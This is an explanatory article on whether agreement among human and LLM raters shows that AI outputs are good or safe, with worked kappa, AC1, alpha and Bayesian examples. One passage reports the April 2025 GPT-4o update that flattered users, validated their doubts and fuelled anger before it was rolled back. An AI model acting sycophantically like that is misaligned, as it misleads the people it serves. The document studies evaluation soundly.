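# Rater agreement as evidence that AI outputs are good or safe

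## What rater agreement is and what is inferred from it

Rater agreement is the extent to which several graders give the same grades to the same AI outputs. It matters most where no answer key exists. For example, nobody can look up whether a chatbot's reply to a worried patient is good, so people or other AI models grade it, and when their grades match, the result looks trustworthy.

Suppose a company has built an assistant that answers questions about medicines. Before release, the team collects 200 of its answers and has five graders (three pharmacists and two language models) mark each one acceptable or unacceptable. All five pass 188 answers and all five fail 2. They split on the remaining 10, and a majority passes 6 of those. The team reports that 97% of the answers passed and that the graders were unanimous on 95%, and concludes that the assistant is ready for release.

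A rater is a person or AI model that grades outputs, and the raters who grade the same material form a panel. Each thing they grade is an item. Here an item is a single answer, but in other studies it is a pair of answers, and the rater picks the better one. An LLM judge is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, used as a rater. The verdict is the result of the panel's votes, either on one item ("acceptable, four to one") or on all the items together ("97% acceptable"). The team's 95% is raw agreement, the share of items on which the raters give the same grade.

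The 97% is the pass rate for the answers, while the 95% measures how often the raters agreed. Agreement would have been just as high if the raters had unanimously failed 190 answers. The team treats the agreement as a reason to believe the pass rate, but whether that is justified depends on facts that neither percentage measures.

Developers rely on similar grades when deciding whether to release a model. In the safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI's primary metric is whether the model avoided output that company policy disallows, and this score can be no more accurate than the grading used to produce it. OpenAI runs the tests without the surrounding safeguards to check that the model's own behavior meets its safety bar.

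### Three uses of an agreement figure

The oldest use of rater agreement is to certify labels. Linguists and social scientists have long asked people to sort texts into categories, and they need some assurance that the labels reflect more than personal whim. Artstein and Poesio, in their 2008 survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, reason that if different people produce consistently similar labels, they have probably come to understand the guidelines in the same way and will keep applying them consistently. For the medicines assistant, this modest claim would mean that the five raters understand "acceptable" in roughly the same way and would apply that understanding to the next 200 answers.

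Researchers also use agreement figures to validate an LLM judge against people. They compare the judge's grades with human grades on a sample, and if the match is good enough they let the judge grade the rest alone. In *LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a paper on legal research tools at Bloomberg, Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues treat the judge as an "artificial rater" and choose among candidate models partly by how well each one agrees with human raters. In a typical argument of this kind, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports that its LLM judges agreed with a panel of five experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another, and takes this as support for using the judges to score its whole benchmark. The reasoning is that an LLM judge can stand in for a human rater if it differs from human raters no more than they differ from one another.

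This practice developed alongside LLM judges, which became common after 2023. Older automatic metrics, which compare an output's wording with a reference answer, worked badly on the long, open-ended answers that chat assistants were by then writing, and human grading was slow and expensive. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) named the alternative "LLM-as-a-judge" and checked it against votes from experts and the public. Their best judge, GPT-4, matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) mentions two other tools from 2023: G-Eval, which had GPT-4 grade text against written criteria, and AlpacaFarm, which simulated human preference votes. Lower cost was another major reason LLM judges spread. In the RAND report *Simpler Is Better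 for Autograders*, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that LLM graders sometimes equaled or beat nonexpert human graders while using less than a thousandth of the time and money.

Agreement with people became the usual credential for these judges partly because human judgment was already the gold standard and data sets of human grades already existed. It was also the right test for Zheng and colleagues, who wanted to know which answers people prefer, since people are the authority on their own preferences. It becomes a problem when researchers apply the same test to questions that people can get wrong, such as whether an answer is accurate or safe. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, complain that researchers adopted correlation with human judgment as their main test without asking which aspects of human judgment the LLM judges were matching, or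 whether the human grades were sound. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), from the same group, describe the resulting workflow, in which users tune a judge, score everything with it, and then report its correlation with a reference of their choice. Dev and colleagues urge benchmark developers to check their graders against domain experts before deployment, which is a reasonable minimum.

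The most ambitious use of rater agreement is to support a claim about the outputs. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects. Three people independently judged whether a reasonable client would accept each result, and the majority decided. The paper reports agreement of 94.4% as a sign of "high reliability", which supports its main finding that the best agent of October 2025 completed 2.5% of the projects acceptably. The medicines team uses agreement in the same way, but to support a favorable verdict.

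Problems often arise when a report takes an agreement figure given for one of these uses and applies it to another. For example, 95% agreement would be good evidence that raters understood their instructions, but a few pages later the report may cite the same figure as evidence that a product is safe.

### Reliability and validity

Suppose five bathroom scales of the same make share a factory fault that makes them read two kilos heavy. A person who weighs 70 kilos steps on each and gets readings of 72.0, 72.1, 71.9, 72.0 and 72.0. The scales agree almost perfectly, but they are all wrong. Comparing the readings can't reveal the fault because every scale has it, and a sixth scale with the same fault would also read about 72. To find the fault, the owner needs an independent check, such as a weight known to be exactly 20 kilos or a scale of a different make.

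Reliability is how consistent a measurement is when someone repeats it or another rater makes it. Validity is whether the measurement captures the property it is said to measure. Scales can give consistent readings and still be invalid as measures of body weight. Chehbouni and colleagues (2025) connect this distinction to random and systematic error. Random error scatters the results and reduces reliability, while systematic error shifts them in the same direction every time and reduces validity. Averaging over more raters reduces random error but not the systematic error that all the raters share.

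Validity can also fail when every reading is correct. If the five scales are repaired and all correctly show 70 kilos, their readings still don't prove that the person is in good health, because they measure only weight. Panels run into both this problem and the factory fault, and the two need different checks.

Reliability still matters. If the scales read 65 one minute and 78 the next, we couldn't use them to judge a person's weight. Artstein and Poesio call reliability a prerequisite for showing validity, but warn that two observers of the same event may share a prejudice and both be objectively wrong. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) applies this warning to LLM judges, noting that four of them could agree and still be wrong. Agreement between very different measures is open to the same doubt. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, Thomas, Craswell and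 colleagues (2026) describe how a score for the relevance of search results might agree closely with users' clicks because both depend on key words in a page's title, in which case neither would be measuring relevance.

### What has to hold for the inference to work

The step from "the raters agree" to "the outputs are good" (or safe, or better than a rival's) depends on four conditions:

1. The agreement exceeds what chance would produce.
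2. The raters do not share the same mistakes.
3. The raters judge the property that is claimed.
4. The verdict would survive small changes in the raters or in the conditions of judging.

Raters who pass nearly everything will agree on most items by chance, even if they never read them, so the medicines team's 95% may be less impressive than it sounds. Chance-corrected agreement accounts for this by counting only agreement beyond what raters would reach by grading at random at their usual rates. The 94.4% that Mazeika and colleagues report is open to the same doubt, since their raters failed almost every project.

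Raters can also agree because they share a mistake. The two LLM judges may have learned an outdated dose limit from the same web pages, and the pharmacists may have learned it from the same handbook. If so, all five will pass an answer that repeats it. This is a false consensus, in which every rater gives the same wrong grade, and it raises the agreement figure as much as a correct consensus would.

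The raters judged safety only if they took "acceptable" to mean safe. If they took it to mean clear, polite and on topic, the panel has shown only that the answers have those qualities. An answer with all three could still lead a patient to take an overdose, and the release decision depends on the answers being safe.

OpenAI met a version of this problem in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the standard tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the update anyway and was rolling it back within days, because the model had begun to flatter people, validate their doubts and fuel their anger. No test in the release process tracked sycophancy, the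 tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. The parallel with rater agreement is loose, since the trial users were not a formal panel and OpenAI gives no agreement figure for them. Still, OpenAI had good evidence that people liked the model and took it as evidence that the model was fit to release.

The choice of raters also matters, because different groups may consider different things when rating the same criterion. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, argues that an agreement figure cannot support the conclusion usually drawn from it unless the report also identifies the panel of raters.

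The medicines case also shows that a release decision can be fragile even when agreement is high. Suppose the company will release the assistant if at least 95% of its answers pass. With 194 passes out of 200, the assistant meets that threshold. The raters were unanimous on 95% of the answers, but 6 of the passes came from split votes on the rest. If a stricter pharmacist replaced a lenient one, or the company reworded the instructions slightly, all 6 might become fails. The assistant would then have 188 passes, or 94%, and would miss the threshold.

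The inference fails if any one condition fails, however well the others are met. Raters who all learned from the outdated handbook could agree far beyond chance, judge exactly the right property, and return the same verdict whenever one of them was replaced by another reader of that handbook, but they would still be passing a dangerous dose. The assistant may be safe even when the inference fails, but the team needs evidence other than the agreement to conclude that it is.

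*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) divides the reliability of LLM judges slightly differently, into the validity of their judgments, their robustness to bias, the independence of their errors and the auditability of the procedure. These mostly overlap with the conditions above. Auditability is not among those conditions because a verdict can be right even if nobody can trace how it was reached, though outsiders will struggle to check anything without it. The paper also uses "reliability" to cover all four properties, including validity, so readers need to check which sense a writer means when a judge is called "reliable".

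Low agreement does not prove that outputs are bad. The pharmacists might have split on 80 of the 200 answers because one of them failed every answer that did not tell the patient to see a doctor, and the answers might still be fine. Artstein and Poesio observe that when raters are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the grading scheme does not suit the material, and the inconsistency alone does not show which. Thomas and colleagues similarly argue that when two evaluations conflict, nobody can justifiably call one right and the other wrong without first testing the validity of each. The 80 disputed answers would not establish whether the medicines team's assistant was safe or dangerous. Somebody would have to read them to find out what the pharmacists disagreed about.

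## Measuring agreement beyond chance

Two raters can reach high raw agreement by chance alone. If each passes 90% of answers at random, they will both pass about 81% and both fail about 1%, so they will agree on about 82%. Several statistics correct for this, but their results can differ widely on safety data, where failures are usually rare. For the same grades, one statistic can be close to 1 and another close to 0.2.

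### A worked example with rare failures

Suppose two raters check 1,000 chatbot outputs for dangerous content. Each flags 20 outputs, but they have only 5 in common.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Rater A passes | 15 | 965 | 980 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The raters agree on 5 + 965 = 970 outputs, so raw agreement is 97%.

The best-known correction for two raters is Cohen's kappa (κ), which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960:

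κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Po is the observed agreement and Pe is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is therefore the agreement the raters achieved beyond chance, as a share of the most they could have achieved. It is 1 when they agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as expected by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Cohen's method estimates Pe by assuming that each rater flags outputs at their own observed rate, independently of the other. Both would flag 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the outputs and both would pass 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604, so Pe is 0.9608. Then κ = (0.97 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.0092 / 0.0392, or about 0.23. In 1,000 outputs, chance alone would produce about 961 matches. The raters matched on 970, which is 9 more than chance out of a possible 39.

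Kappa is low here because flags are rare. If each rater instead flagged 500 outputs and they shared 485 of those flags, they would still disagree on 30 outputs and raw agreement would still be 97%, but Pe would fall to 0.5 and kappa would rise to 0.94. Those 30 disagreements would leave only 15 of each rater's 500 flags unmatched, compared with 15 of 20 when flags are rare.

When one rater flags an output, the other also flags it in only 5 out of 20 cases, or 25%, but when one rater passes an output, the other also passes it 98.5% of the time. If the raters flag different numbers of outputs, the usual formula for agreement on flagged cases is 2a / (2a + b + c), where a is the number of outputs both raters flagged, and b and c are the numbers that only the first and only the second rater flagged. Some reports instead divide the number of shared flags by the number of outputs that either rater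 flagged, which here gives 5 out of 35, or 14%, so a report has to include the formula it used.

The raters are not guessing, since they share five flags and chance would produce less than one. But a company relying on either rater alone would miss most of what the other considers dangerous, and the 97% agreement figure doesn't show this.

### The dispute over kappa

Many researchers regard kappa as broken on data like these. A Pe of 0.96 describes two raters who hand out flags by lottery, whereas real raters read the outputs, and most of the 965 shared passes are probably harmless outputs that both correctly recognized as harmless. The statistician Kilem Gwet therefore proposed a different estimate of chance. AgreeStat's *Constructing Agreement Coefficients*, a chapter by Gwet, presents the resulting statistic, AC1, as a "paradox-resistant" alternative. The paradox is that kappa can be low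 while raw agreement is high. AC1 has the same form as kappa, but with

Pe = [Σ πk(1 − πk)] / (K − 1)

where K is the number of categories, πk is the average share of grades that the raters put in category k, and Σ means adding up over the categories. In the example, Pe = 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.98 × 0.02 = 0.0392, and AC1 = (0.97 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392), or about 0.97. According to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, Gwet objects that kappa's chance term can take any value up to 1, when it should never exceed 0.5. The AC1 term cannot exceed 0.5.

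*High Agreement and High Prevalence* (Zec, Soriani and colleagues, 2017) describes three evaluators who classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomized individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84%, but kappa was 0.04. AC1 was 0.88, which Zec and colleagues found far more plausible. They suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate to use.

Their counts also support the opposing view, that the near-zero kappa reflects real disagreement. One evaluator labeled 4 trials "community", another 6, and the third none. The published figures imply that only one trial received the label from two evaluators. The three agreed that most trials randomized individuals, but they barely agreed on which ones did not.

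If the two raters in the safety example still flag 20 outputs each but never the same one, raw agreement falls only to 96%. Kappa falls to −0.02, while AC1 is still 0.96. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports that when all the agreement lies in one category, AC1 stays very close to raw agreement even though kappa is negative. AC1 is a poor basis for a claim about failures because it can reach 0.96 when two safety raters have never found the same failure.

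Kappa is the better warning here, but it is unstable when there are few flags. Three more shared flags would raise it from 0.23 to 0.39, and three fewer would lower it to 0.08. In Zec and colleagues' trial data, the 95% confidence interval around the kappa of 0.04 ran from −1 to 1, the whole range of the scale, so that kappa can't show whether the raters agreed or disagreed.

Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities* that almost all experts consider raw agreement the most flawed index. But the experts disagree about which estimate of chance is legitimate, and even about whether it should depend on the number of categories, the imbalance between them or the difficulty of the task. A safety report doesn't need to wait for them to agree. If it prints the four counts and the agreement on flagged cases, readers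 can compute whichever statistic they prefer and see how well the raters agreed on the cases that matter.

Reporting agreement separately for each category matters more when there are several kinds of failure. Raters might agree well on violent threats but badly on dangerous medical advice, and an overall figure would hide the difference. In *Measuring agreement among several raters*, Moons and Vandervieren (2025) calculate a kappa for each category before pooling them. With only two categories, both kappas are the same, so a pass-or-fail panel still needs the plain percentage agreement on flagged cases.

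### More raters, missing grades and ordered scales

Fleiss' kappa extends the method to any fixed number of raters by counting pairs. If J raters grade an item and x of them choose a given category, the agreement on that item is

Pi = Σ x(x − 1) / [J(J − 1)]

with the sum running over the categories. Po is the average of Pi over all items. Pe is the sum of the squared category shares, pooled across raters. Unlike Cohen's version, this treats the raters as interchangeable, with one common flagging rate. When two raters flag equally often, as in the safety example, the two kappas are identical.

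The medicines panel shows why it matters to count agreeing pairs of raters. The team reported that its raters were unanimous on 95% of the 200 answers, so they split on 10, but Fleiss' kappa also depends on how they split. If every split was four to one, each split item has a Pi of 0.6, Po is 98% and kappa is 0.68. If every split was three to two, Pi is 0.4, Po is 97% and kappa is 0.54.

Fleiss' formula needs the same number of grades for every item, which real panels often fail to deliver. Krippendorff's alpha, from the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with gaps. It starts from disagreement:

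α = 1 − Do / De

Do is the average disagreement between grades of the same item, and De is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the grades among the items. An item with only one grade is left out because there is nothing to compare it with. Researchers can also choose how much each disagreement counts in alpha, so that on a five-point scale a 1 against a 5 can count more than a 4 against a 5. In the rare-failure example, alpha is almost identical to kappa, so the dispute described above applies to it too.

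For two raters on an ordered scale, weighted kappa gives similar partial credit for near misses, and Gwet's AC2 does the same for AC1. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items, as opposed to differences between raters and noise. *Quality, Readability, Understandability, and Actionability of AI Chatbots' Responses*, a 2026 study of chatbot answers to dental patients, uses this version for the reliability of a single rater:

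ICC(2,1) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (R − 1)MSE + R(MSR − MSE)/n]

There are R raters and n items. MSB, MSR and MSE are the mean squares from an analysis of variance: for differences between items, for differences between raters and for what is left over. For the average score of all R raters, the formula is

ICC(2,R) = (MSB − MSE) / [MSB + (MSR − MSE)/n]

The average of several raters' scores is usually more reliable than a single rater's scores. In *Comparative Evaluation of a New Autonomous AI Agent Versus Frontier LLMs* (2026), three evaluators scored AI-written leaflets for the families of sick children. The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) was 0.24 for a single evaluator and 0.48 for the average of the three. The paper also withdrew an earlier Fleiss' kappa of 0.91. When a report doesn't specify which ICC it gives, readers can mistake the reliability of the average for that of a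 single rater, which was half as high in this study.

The choice of agreement statistic matters less when raters use a short scale and rarely differ by much. *Do large language models differ in their pharmacology-related response quality* (2026) reports 324 paired ratings in which two experts never differed by more than a point. They gave identical scores 91% of the time, and kappa was 0.80, weighted kappa 0.83 and ICC 0.83.

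| Statistic | Number of raters | Missing grades | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | Two; with more, count agreeing pairs or unanimous items | Uses items that both raters graded | Any, but near misses count as full disagreements |
| Cohen's kappa | Two | Uses items that both raters graded | Unordered categories; weighted version for ordered scales |
| Fleiss' kappa | Two or more | Needs the same number of grades per item | Unordered categories |
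| Krippendorff's alpha | Two or more | Allows gaps | Unordered, ordered or numerical |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more | Basic formula needs complete grades; extended versions exist | Unordered categories; AC2 for ordered scales |
| Intraclass correlation | Two or more | Usual formulas need complete grades | Numerical scores |

### Overlapping statistics and discarded grades

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) show in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* that Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all the same number on pass-or-fail grades. Reporting several of them therefore adds no evidence beyond reporting one. In the rare-failure example, all five equal (5 × 965 − 15 × 15) / (20 × 980), or 0.23. Kappa matches them here because both raters flag 20 outputs. It falls below a positive phi when one rater flags more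 than the other, so a gap between kappa and phi is a useful sign that the raters flag at different rates.

Rao and Callison-Burch also audited 24 papers on LLM judges. The papers that listed several correlations mostly did so for graded scores, where the correlations can differ, so the audit does not show that false corroboration is widespread in the field. It did find that papers handled ties, refusals, invalid outputs and "cannot assess" responses inconsistently. Some dropped them and others counted them as a valid grade, and they almost never presented this as a deliberate choice.

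The way researchers handle "cannot assess" answers changes the measured agreement. Rao and Callison-Burch construct an example of 100 items in which both the human and the judge can give that answer. Leaving out every item with such an answer gives 71% agreement and a kappa of 0.42. Counting "cannot assess" as a fail gives 70% and 0.39, and keeping it as a third grade gives 60% and 0.37. Leaving items out is especially risky in safety work. If an LLM judge refuses to grade the 40 most alarming outputs and the researchers drop them, the agreement figure covers only the less alarming outputs. Researchers should at least report how many items they left out for this reason.

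### Raw agreement and kappa in LLM judges

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, June 2026) is the largest comparison of these figures for LLM judges. It tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where human experts had chosen the better of two answers or called a tie, the judges' raw agreement with the experts ranged from 79% to 85%, but their kappas ranged from 0.38 to 0.51. Each judge's raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa.

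Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. With three equally common grades, Pe is about one third, and 85% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap probably comes from ties. The raw figure leaves out every comparison that the experts called a tie, while kappa seems to include them, so a judge's failure to recognize ties lowers only kappa. Norman and colleagues also suggest that balanced grades raise chance agreement, but they lower it. The 85% is still misleading, partly because it describes only the comparisons in which the experts had a preference.

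The choice of benchmark also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B ranked 5th by kappa on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges can identify objectively correct answers. (The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but its table of ranks gives 15.) Eleven of the 21 judges moved by at least four places. Some of this movement arose because the judges' kappas all fell within a range of 0.14 on MT-Bench, compared with 0.60 on JudgeBench, so tiny differences on MT-Bench can change the order. But Llama's kappa also dropped from 0.47 to 0.28, so a team that had chosen it for its MT-Bench rank would have had a poor judge of correctness.

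### A rater's agreement with itself

All the figures so far measure agreement between different raters. Researchers can also give a rater the same items again and measure how often the grades match, using the same statistics. This self-agreement, or intra-rater reliability, does not show whether anybody else would give those grades.

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three open-weight LLM judges three times each on identical prompts, with sampling on, so the models chose their words with some randomness. When the judges compared answers from MT-Bench, Krippendorff's alpha across the three runs was 0.27 for Llama 3.1, 0.51 for a DeepSeek-R1 model and 0.56 for Qwen 3. Even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict all three times on only 61% of items. The alphas were higher, from 0.33 to 0.79, on the simpler task of deciding whether a summary was consistent with its source article.

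Taking the majority of the three runs raised the judges' accuracy against human labels on the summaries by 1 to 2.5 percentage points. Turning sampling off lowered each judge's accuracy by less than a point compared with a typical single run. Haldar and Hockenmaier see this as a trade-off between consistency and performance, but the drop was no larger than the normal variation between runs, so the evidence for a trade-off is weak.

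These judges are old, and repeatability depends heavily on settings. Norman and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero to remove most of the randomness, and found alphas between 0.89 and 0.99 for repeated runs on MT-Bench. But highly repeatable judges can still be biased. The most repeatable one, Qwen 3 8B (alpha 0.992), also had the worst position bias, a tendency to favor an answer because of where it appears. Over pairs shown in both orders, an unbiased judge would choose the first position half the time. Qwen 3 8B was off by 19 percentage points, and Gemini 2.5 Flash (alpha 0.988) was off by 12.5. A judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable, which is why Norman and colleagues' proposed validation protocol includes a test with the answers swapped.

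A judge can also give repeatable scores that don't agree with people's. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, two small local judges scored 300 responses three times each, on a scale from 0 to 100. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of responses and Qwen2.5-7B for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.28 and 0.34, and both scored too generously, LLaMA by 23 points on average. Inconsistent human ratings can't explain the low correlations, because the nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.97 with one another. In safety grading, a judge may likewise pass forbidden actions consistently.

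### Where the cut-offs come from

Papers often end their discussion of agreement by comparing their figure with a cut-off. The most common cut-off for kappa is 0.61, where "substantial" agreement begins on a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977. Agreement above 0.80 is labelled "almost perfect". Landis and Koch offered the scale as a useful guideline but, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes, acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

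The cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.80 come from Krippendorff's work on content analysis, the systematic coding of texts. Researchers in that tradition rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.80, and discard anything lower. This is more sensible than a scale of adjectives because it ties the number to a decision. They are also expected to set a higher minimum when mistakes would do more harm, so a panel judging whether a chatbot gives out lethal doses should need a higher alpha than a panel sorting newspaper articles by topic. But 0.80 is still a convention, and nobody derived it from the harm that a given number of bad labels would do.

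The cut-offs also don't transfer between statistics. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one set of psychiatric diagnoses gave both a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025) calls it inappropriate to apply the kappa labels to AC1 for this reason, but some researchers use one threshold for both. *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, for example, counts 0.80 as excellent on either statistic.

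Even for kappa alone, the same raters can score above a cut-off on one set of outputs and below it on another. Suppose two raters each catch 90% of dangerous outputs, correctly pass 98% of safe ones, and make mistakes independently. If half the outputs are dangerous, their kappa will be about 0.78. If 2% are dangerous, it will be about 0.42, although their accuracy on each kind of output is unchanged. The medicines panel's kappa could be above or below both 0.61 and 0.667, depending on whether its ten split votes were four to one or three to two.

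Meeting a cut-off on any of these statistics, however high, does not show that the grades are correct, because none of the formulas includes the correct grade. Suppose the two safety raters misread the form and recorded every grade backwards, so that each flagged the 980 outputs they considered safe and passed the 20 they considered dangerous. Raw agreement would still be 97%, kappa and alpha about 0.23, and AC1 about 0.97.

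## When agreement makes a verdict more likely to be right

Raters' agreement to pass an output is evidence that it is good if they would be much less likely to agree to pass a bad one. The strength of that evidence depends on how common bad outputs are, how often each rater passes good and bad outputs, and whether the raters miss the same bad outputs. Agreement statistics don't include these figures, but with estimates of them, one can calculate how likely a unanimously passed output is to be good.

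### Bayes' rule for votes

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, and it is simplest in terms of odds. If 10% of a system's outputs are bad, the odds that an output is good are 9 to 1 before anyone grades it. The votes then change the odds:

odds after the votes = odds before the votes × P(votes | good) / P(votes | bad)

P(votes | good) is the probability of getting those votes if the output is good. The likelihood ratio is P(votes | good) divided by P(votes | bad). Votes that are equally likely for good and bad outputs have a ratio of 1, so they don't change the odds that the output is good.

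Suppose each rater passes 90% of good outputs and 30% of bad ones. A pass has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3 = 3, so it raises the odds that an output is good from 9:1 to 27:1. Of the outputs that the rater passes, 1 in 28, or 3.6%, is still bad.

If three raters make their mistakes independently, their ratios multiply, so a unanimous pass multiplies the odds that an output is good by 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. That raises the odds from 9 to 1 to 243 to 1, which means about 0.4% of the outputs that pass unanimously are bad. Equivalently, out of 1,000 outputs, all three raters would pass about 656 of the 900 good ones and about 3 of the 100 bad ones.

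A split vote is much weaker evidence. A fail has a ratio of 0.1 / 0.7, or one seventh, so two passes and a fail multiply the odds by only 9/7. About 8% of the outputs with that vote are bad, only slightly fewer than the 10% that were bad before grading.

The starting odds matter as much as the votes. If 90% of the outputs were bad, a unanimous pass from the same three raters would still multiply the odds that an output is good by 27, but this would only raise them from 1:9 to 3:1. A quarter of the outputs they all passed would be bad.

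### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a panel comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, in 1785. His theorem covers majority votes between two options, one of which is correct. It has two assumptions:

- **Competence:** each voter has the same probability p of being right, and p is more than one half.
- **Independence:** whether one voter is right has no bearing on whether another is.

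The probability that a majority of n voters is right, for odd n, is then

P(majority right) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. This probability rises as the panel grows and approaches 1.

Each rater in the example correctly judges 90% of good outputs and 70% of bad ones. A majority vote of three raters correctly judges about 97% of good outputs and 78% of bad ones. With eleven raters, those figures rise to more than 99.9% and about 92%.

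For grading, both of Condorcet's assumptions have to hold separately for good outputs and for bad ones. If 90% of outputs are good, raters who pass 90% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones are right 85% of the time overall. But they are wrong about most bad outputs, so adding raters makes the majority more likely to pass a bad output. A majority of eleven would pass about 75% of them. A unanimous pass would still be evidence that an output is good, because each rater is 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5 times as likely to pass a good output as a bad one. This holds whenever independent raters pass good outputs more often than bad ones, which is a weaker requirement than Condorcet's.

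Modern versions of the theorem also require raters to be independent, but only given the truth. This means that among the bad outputs, one rater's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, and likewise among the good ones. Competent raters agree more than chance would predict because they are all responding to the quality of the outputs, and this agreement doesn't violate the requirement. You can't tell from a high kappa whether raters meet this requirement, because kappa doesn't separate good outputs from bad.

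Raters can work separately and still not be independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even when voters never influence each other, their votes still have common causes, such as shared evidence, shared concepts or the same distracting conditions. These causes usually push votes in the same direction, so one rater's error makes it more likely that the others are wrong too.

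### A shared blind spot

Suppose that 20% of the bad outputs contain a mistake that none of the raters can detect, like the outdated dose limit that the medicines team's five raters had all learned. Each rater passes all of these and 12.5% of the other bad outputs. Each therefore still passes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 30% of bad outputs overall, so testing the raters one at a time would show them to be as good as before.

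The panel is much worse, however. The probability that three raters all pass a bad output is now

0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 0.2016

instead of 0.027. For a good output it is still 0.9³ = 0.729. A unanimous pass therefore multiplies the odds by 0.729 / 0.2016, or about 3.6, instead of 27. About 3% of the unanimously passed outputs are bad, more than seven times as many as with independent raters. A single rater's pass left 3.6% bad, so the second and third raters have added very little.

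The blind spot also makes a split vote better evidence than a unanimous one. Only 1.5% of the outputs that pass by two votes to one are bad, half the rate for unanimous passes, because a single fail shows that the output isn't one of the bad ones that every rater passes. This reversal depends on the blind spot being total, with every rater always missing those outputs, so it would be foolish to prefer split votes in practice. But it shows how much a shared mistake can contribute to a unanimous vote.

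Adding more raters can't remove the blind spot. With a very large panel of this kind, the majority would be right about every good output and about 80% of the bad ones, but it would still pass the other 20%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of Condorcet's theorem with this result. Majority verdicts still become more accurate as the panel grows, but only up to a limit set by the evidence available to the group. Even an enormous panel gets an item wrong when the evidence about it is misleading.

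The same kind of floor exists outside voting. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) describe a standard test for prime numbers, each round of which lets a non-prime through at most a quarter of the time. In theory, 64 rounds should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But they estimate a chance of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that, over a month, a memory fault will make the program accept every number. That is far larger than 2⁻¹²⁸, and running more rounds on the same computer does not reduce it.

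### Unanimity that is too complete

As the panel with the blind spot grows, a unanimous pass eventually becomes evidence that an output is bad. If each rater independently passes 90% of good outputs, ten raters will all pass a given good output only 35% of the time, and 16 will do so only 18.5% of the time. But because of the shared blind spot, at least 20% of bad outputs get a unanimous pass however many raters there are. So with 16 or more raters, a unanimous pass is more likely for a bad output than for a good one.

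Gunn and colleagues found the same pattern in several settings. In their simplest example, archaeologists want to know whether a Roman pot came from Britain or Italy, and begin with even odds. A test for a trace element is positive for 70% of British pots and 30% of Italian ones. But the makers of 1% of pots added the element themselves, and those pots test positive 90% of the time wherever they came from. Repeated positive results at first make a British origin more likely. Its probability peaks at about 95% after five positives, then falls back toward 50% as it becomes more likely that the pot's maker added the element.

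The probability that the pot is British levels off at 50% because contamination is equally common in both countries and so doesn't indicate where a pot was made. If 80% of contaminated pots were British, the probability would level off at 80%. In the grading example, all the blind-spot outputs are bad, so the probability that an output is good keeps falling toward zero.

Gunn and colleagues also model police line-ups, taking the witnesses' error rates from an earlier experiment. They assume that 1% of line-ups are so biased that witnesses pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, the probability of guilt peaks at about 94% with three unanimous witnesses and falls as more witnesses agree. Gunn and colleagues see similar reasoning behind a rule in the Talmud that a court of 23 judges had to acquit a defendant whom it condemned unanimously.

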